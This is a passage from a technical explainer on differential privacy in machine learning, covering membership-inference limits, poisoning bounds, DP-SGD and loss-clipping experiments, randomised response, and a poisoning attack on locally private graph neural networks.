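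The model can still learn a pattern that many records share, because their contributions add up. Learning it is harder than in ordinary training because the noise affects every parameter. In a model with 250,000 parameters, the noise in one step has a length of about 500, while the sum of a hundred clipped gradients has a length of at most 100. The algorithm therefore needs many steps to learn the pattern, and each step weakens the privacy guarantee.

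### The limit on membership inference

The definition puts a ceiling on every membership-inference attack. Let S be the set of models that would lead the attacker to call a given record a member. If the record was in the training data, the probability of ending up in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, that probability is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

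The table shows the ceiling when δ is negligible.

| ε | Most members found at 0.1% false positives | Most members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 15% | no limit |
| 8 | no limit | no limit |

At ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the formula allows a true-positive rate of up to 298%, which rules out nothing. Applying the definition to the models that lead the attacker to answer "non-member" gives a ceiling of 99.97%, which is no more useful. With a large ε, the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack, but the attack may still fail.

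Poisoning does not raise the limit that differential privacy sets on membership inference. The definition covers every pair of datasets that differ by one record, even when an attacker wrote half of the other records, because the attacker's records are in both datasets. Tramèr and colleagues make this argument but did not test it by training with differential privacy. Their attack with eight mislabelled copies of the target found 59% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be impossible against any algorithm with an ε below 6.4 and a negligible δ.

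The differential privacy guarantee applies to a single record, so it is weaker for a person who has several records in the data. If a clinic holds five records of the same patient, removing the patient removes all five. At ε = 1, the maximum factor by which this can change the probability of any result then grows from about 2.7 to e⁵, or about 148.

### Why accuracy gets much less protection

Differential privacy also limits how much an attacker can damage a model, but this protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. Changing one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so poisoning k records can multiply it by up to e^(kε).

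Suppose private training on clean data produces a useless model 1% of the time. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can raise that rate to at most 2.7%, but with 47 the guarantee no longer rules out a useless model every time. With ε = 1, it takes only five poisoned records to reach that point. These numbers do not depend on the size of the dataset.

Ma and colleagues proved the general version. They describe the attacker's aim by a cost, such as the squared distance between the trained model and a model the attacker wants. If the cost cannot be negative and δ is zero, then

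expected cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) × expected cost before.

The attacker must therefore alter, add or delete at least ln(τ)/ε records to cut the expected cost to 1/τ of its original value. Halving the cost takes at least seven records at ε = 0.1 and at least one at ε = 1, and the attacker can never bring it to zero.

That last guarantee does not hold when δ is above zero. For a cost that starts at half its maximum, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.00001, the formula's lower bound on the cost falls to zero once the attacker controls 86 records.

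All these figures are lower limits on the number of records an attacker must alter, and real attacks may need far more. Ma and colleagues tested attacks on two simpler kinds of private training, one that adds a random term to the training objective and one that adds noise to the finished model. Their attacker knew the whole dataset and the algorithm but not the random noise. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough records, but they did less damage than the theory allows, so either private training resists poisoning better than the proof shows or a better attack exists.

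### What DP-SGD did to poisoned records

Chen and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their own attack, which adds 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mostly with wrong labels, to expose which images of one class were in the training data. The network fitted the poisoned images when trained without DP-SGD, but with it, the loss on those images rose during training and the network predicted their wrong labels no more often than chance.

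The next table compares DP-SGD with two ordinary ways of preventing overfitting. All four rows are for poisoned ResNet50 networks with only the final layers trained. "Found" is again the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Defence | Test accuracy | AUC | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 0.93 | 7.4% |
| Early stopping | 84.9% | 0.57 | 1.1% |
| Stronger weight penalty | 80.6% | 0.52 | 1.2% |
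| DP-SGD, ε = 3.1 | 73.5% | 0.53 | 1.0% |

DP-SGD lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points and hid members no better than the weight penalty, which Chen and colleagues judged the best compromise. The comparison is not quite fair to DP-SGD, because the attack applied a single threshold to all records, and a stronger attack might still find members that the weight penalty had hidden. Chen and colleagues ran a stronger attack with shadow models, but only on unprotected networks. DP-SGD limits any attack to finding at most about 22% of members at that false-positive rate, while the weight penalty sets no such limit.

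Without poisoning, DP-SGD reached 70.5% accuracy and early stopping reached 77.1%, both lower than with poisoning. Wrong labels do not normally improve a network's accuracy, so the clean and poisoned runs may have differed in some other way.

When the attack used correct labels and slightly altered images, the network learned a small share of the poisoned images despite DP-SGD. The developer fixes the amount of noise before training, which rules out Chen and colleagues' suggestion that DP-SGD adds more noise against wrong labels because they do more harm. Perhaps some altered cat images still looked enough like cats for the network to classify them correctly from what it had learned on clean images.

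### Limiting the loss without adding noise

Tramèr and colleagues tried a defence that needs less computation because it limits each record's loss instead of its gradient. If a record's loss exceeds a bound, the algorithm scales it down to the bound before computing the gradient. The defence adds no noise and gives no guarantee, but it directly limits the influence of outliers.

With a bound of 1, scaling begins when the model gives a record's label a probability below 37%. At that point, the record pulls on the score for its label with its maximum strength, 0.63. If mislabelled copies push the probability down to 2.4%, the loss is 3.7 and scaling cuts the pull from 0.98 to 0.26. Adding more mislabelled copies therefore weakens the original record's influence.

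The experiment on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern. One mislabelled copy still helped the attacker, but at low false-positive rates, further copies made the attack less effective than it was without poisoning. The attack without poisoning lost little of its success.

A bound of 0.001 reduced the ordinary attack's success almost to the level of guessing, but poisoning could still raise it up to threefold. The networks' test accuracy also fell from 91% to 87%, which is about 45% more errors.

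The moderate bound had no effect against a partner who gives half of the pooled data the same label. In that attack, the model gives a typical honest record's label a probability near 50%, a loss of only 0.69. The record stays below the bound, which probably explains why the defence failed. With a much tighter bound, the poisoned data severely reduced the model's accuracy.

### The cost of private training in 2025 and 2026

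Private training from scratch still greatly reduces accuracy on all but the easiest image datasets. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still uses a 2022 result, 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1, as its benchmark for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. The same type of network exceeds 95% without privacy. The paper's own method reaches 82.96% at ε = 1, but its guarantee is weaker because it protects only the images, not their labels.

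Improved versions of DP-SGD are still less accurate than training without privacy. *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering* (2025) reports accuracy of about 54% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and nearly 65% at ε = 8 with a small network. On CIFAR-100, with a larger network, it reports about 11% at ε = 1. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports 55% to 68% for ordinary DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 across three levels of privacy, and 64% to 73% for its own method. Ordinary DP-SGD loses little accuracy on an easy task such as recognizing handwritten digits, where it scores 96% to 99%.

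Developers get much better results if they start from a network already trained on public images and use private training only to adapt it. According to *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), this reaches 83.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8. Training from scratch on ImageNet at the same ε reaches 39.2% at best. With pretraining, the privacy guarantee covers only the private images used for adaptation.

Many of the better accuracies were achieved at ε = 8, where the formula gives no useful limit on the success of an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate. A developer who chooses that setting relies on tests to show that attacks fail in practice.

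TabPATE, a method by Wahdany and colleagues, uses noise to protect the private rows that a tabular foundation model is given as context. It divides these rows among several copies of the model, so each copy gets only its own share. The copies vote on the labels of synthetic rows, and the method adds noise to the vote counts before it chooses each label. The labelled synthetic rows then replace the private ones as the model's context. One private row can change only one vote, and the noise hides a change of that size.

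On the German Credit data, LiRA found 10.9% of the rows in an unprotected context at a false-positive rate of 1%. With TabPATE, it did little better than guessing at both ε = 1 and ε = 10. Wahdany and colleagues did not test TabPATE against the attack that uses mislabelled copies, which had exposed almost every row of the same dataset without protection. At ε = 1, the guarantee means such an attack can find at most 2.7% of members, but at ε = 10 it sets no useful limit.

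The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. At ε = 10, balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes) stayed at 78% on census incomes but fell from 86% to 74% on electricity prices. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 2,600 rows, it fell from 91% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Random label flips can themselves provide differential privacy. In randomised response, each person reports the true label with probability

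e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1),

where K is the number of classes, and otherwise reports one of the wrong labels at random. With ten classes and ε = 2, people report the true label 45% of the time and each wrong label 6% of the time. An observer who sees the report "diabetic" can therefore raise the odds of that diagnosis, relative to any other, by a factor of at most 7.4, which is e².

Although 55% of the labels are false, the true class is still the one reported most often, so a model can learn from them. By the K-class formula for random flips, this flip rate shrinks the differences between classifiers to 0.39 of their size, so the developer needs about 6.6 times as many records. At ε = 1, the flip rate is 77% and the developer needs about 46 times as many. Correcting the loss is easier here than with accidental errors, because the developer knows the flip rates exactly.

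Randomised response hides a person's label but not the person's presence in the data. It leaves the input unchanged, and a false label can make the record easier for an attacker who learns or guesses that label to detect. A hospital that wants to hide who its patients are needs a method that protects whole records, such as DP-SGD.

The method also gives dishonest participants extra weight. At ε = 2, an honest participant reports the true class 45% of the time and each other class 6% of the time, a gap of 39 percentage points. Someone who skips the randomisation and always reports the same false label has about 2.6 times as much effect as an honest participant, and almost seven times as much at ε = 1.

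### Poisoning a locally private system

Randomised response is a form of local differential privacy, in which people add noise on their own devices before sending anything to a server. In March 2026, Varun, Hong and colleagues tested such a system in *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*. It classifies the members of a network, such as Facebook pages or scientific papers linked by citations. Each member's device randomises the member's label and features, and the server averages the features of linked members to cancel out some of the noise.

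The attacker either added new members with random features and labels, or flipped the labels of the existing members with the most links before the devices added their noise. The table gives additions as a share of the original members, so adding 50% results in a poisoning rate α of 33%. The last column shows the accuracy that an undamaged model would appear to have if half of the test labels were false.

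| Test accuracy (%) | 10% added | 50% added | 10% flipped | 50% flipped | Undamaged model, 50% false test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.2 | 75.7 | 67.9 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| PubMed | 78.2 | 79.1 | 72.1 | 44.5 | 44.6 |
| Facebook | 82.4 | 81.9 | 75.2 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| LastFM | 72.4 | 72.8 | 65.3 | 36.0 | 37.7 |

Varun and colleagues conclude that label flipping succeeds against locally private models and that adding members does not. The first conclusion is doubtful because the flips probably reached the test set, in which case the model may have lost little real accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy expected if the flips only made test labels false, calculated with the K-class formula from the accuracy with 10% added members. It is within two percentage points of the measured accuracy on all four datasets. Varun and colleagues also describe flipping labels across the whole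 graph and do not mention excluding the test members. They give no results for the same attacks on a model without privacy, so the effect of the added noise on robustness remains unknown.

Their attack on privacy is more convincing. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1, and the device answers "yes" 27% of the time for a 0 and 73% of the time for a 1. This satisfies local differential privacy with ε = 1, and the server can never be sure of the true value. The device computes the probability of "yes" from the straight line through those two points. An attacker who can shift the feature without seeing it subtracts 0.58. A 0 becomes −0.58, where the probability of "yes" is exactly zero, and a 1 becomes 0.42, where it is 46%, so any "yes" proves that the feature was a 1.

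The attack needs someone who can tamper with the device's data and a server that knows which members were altered. Under those conditions, 97.4% to 100% of its inferences were correct on the four datasets. An earlier attempt to recover the features without poisoning, by averaging the noisy values of linked members, had failed almost completely.

The attack is consistent with the rule that differential privacy also covers poisoned data, because the device's guarantee assumed features between 0 and 1 and the program never enforced that range. Varun and colleagues propose that each device check the range before adding noise. The probability of "yes" then stays between 27% and 73%, so no answer is conclusive. DP-SGD does not have this gap because it clips every gradient itself, however extreme the record that produced it.
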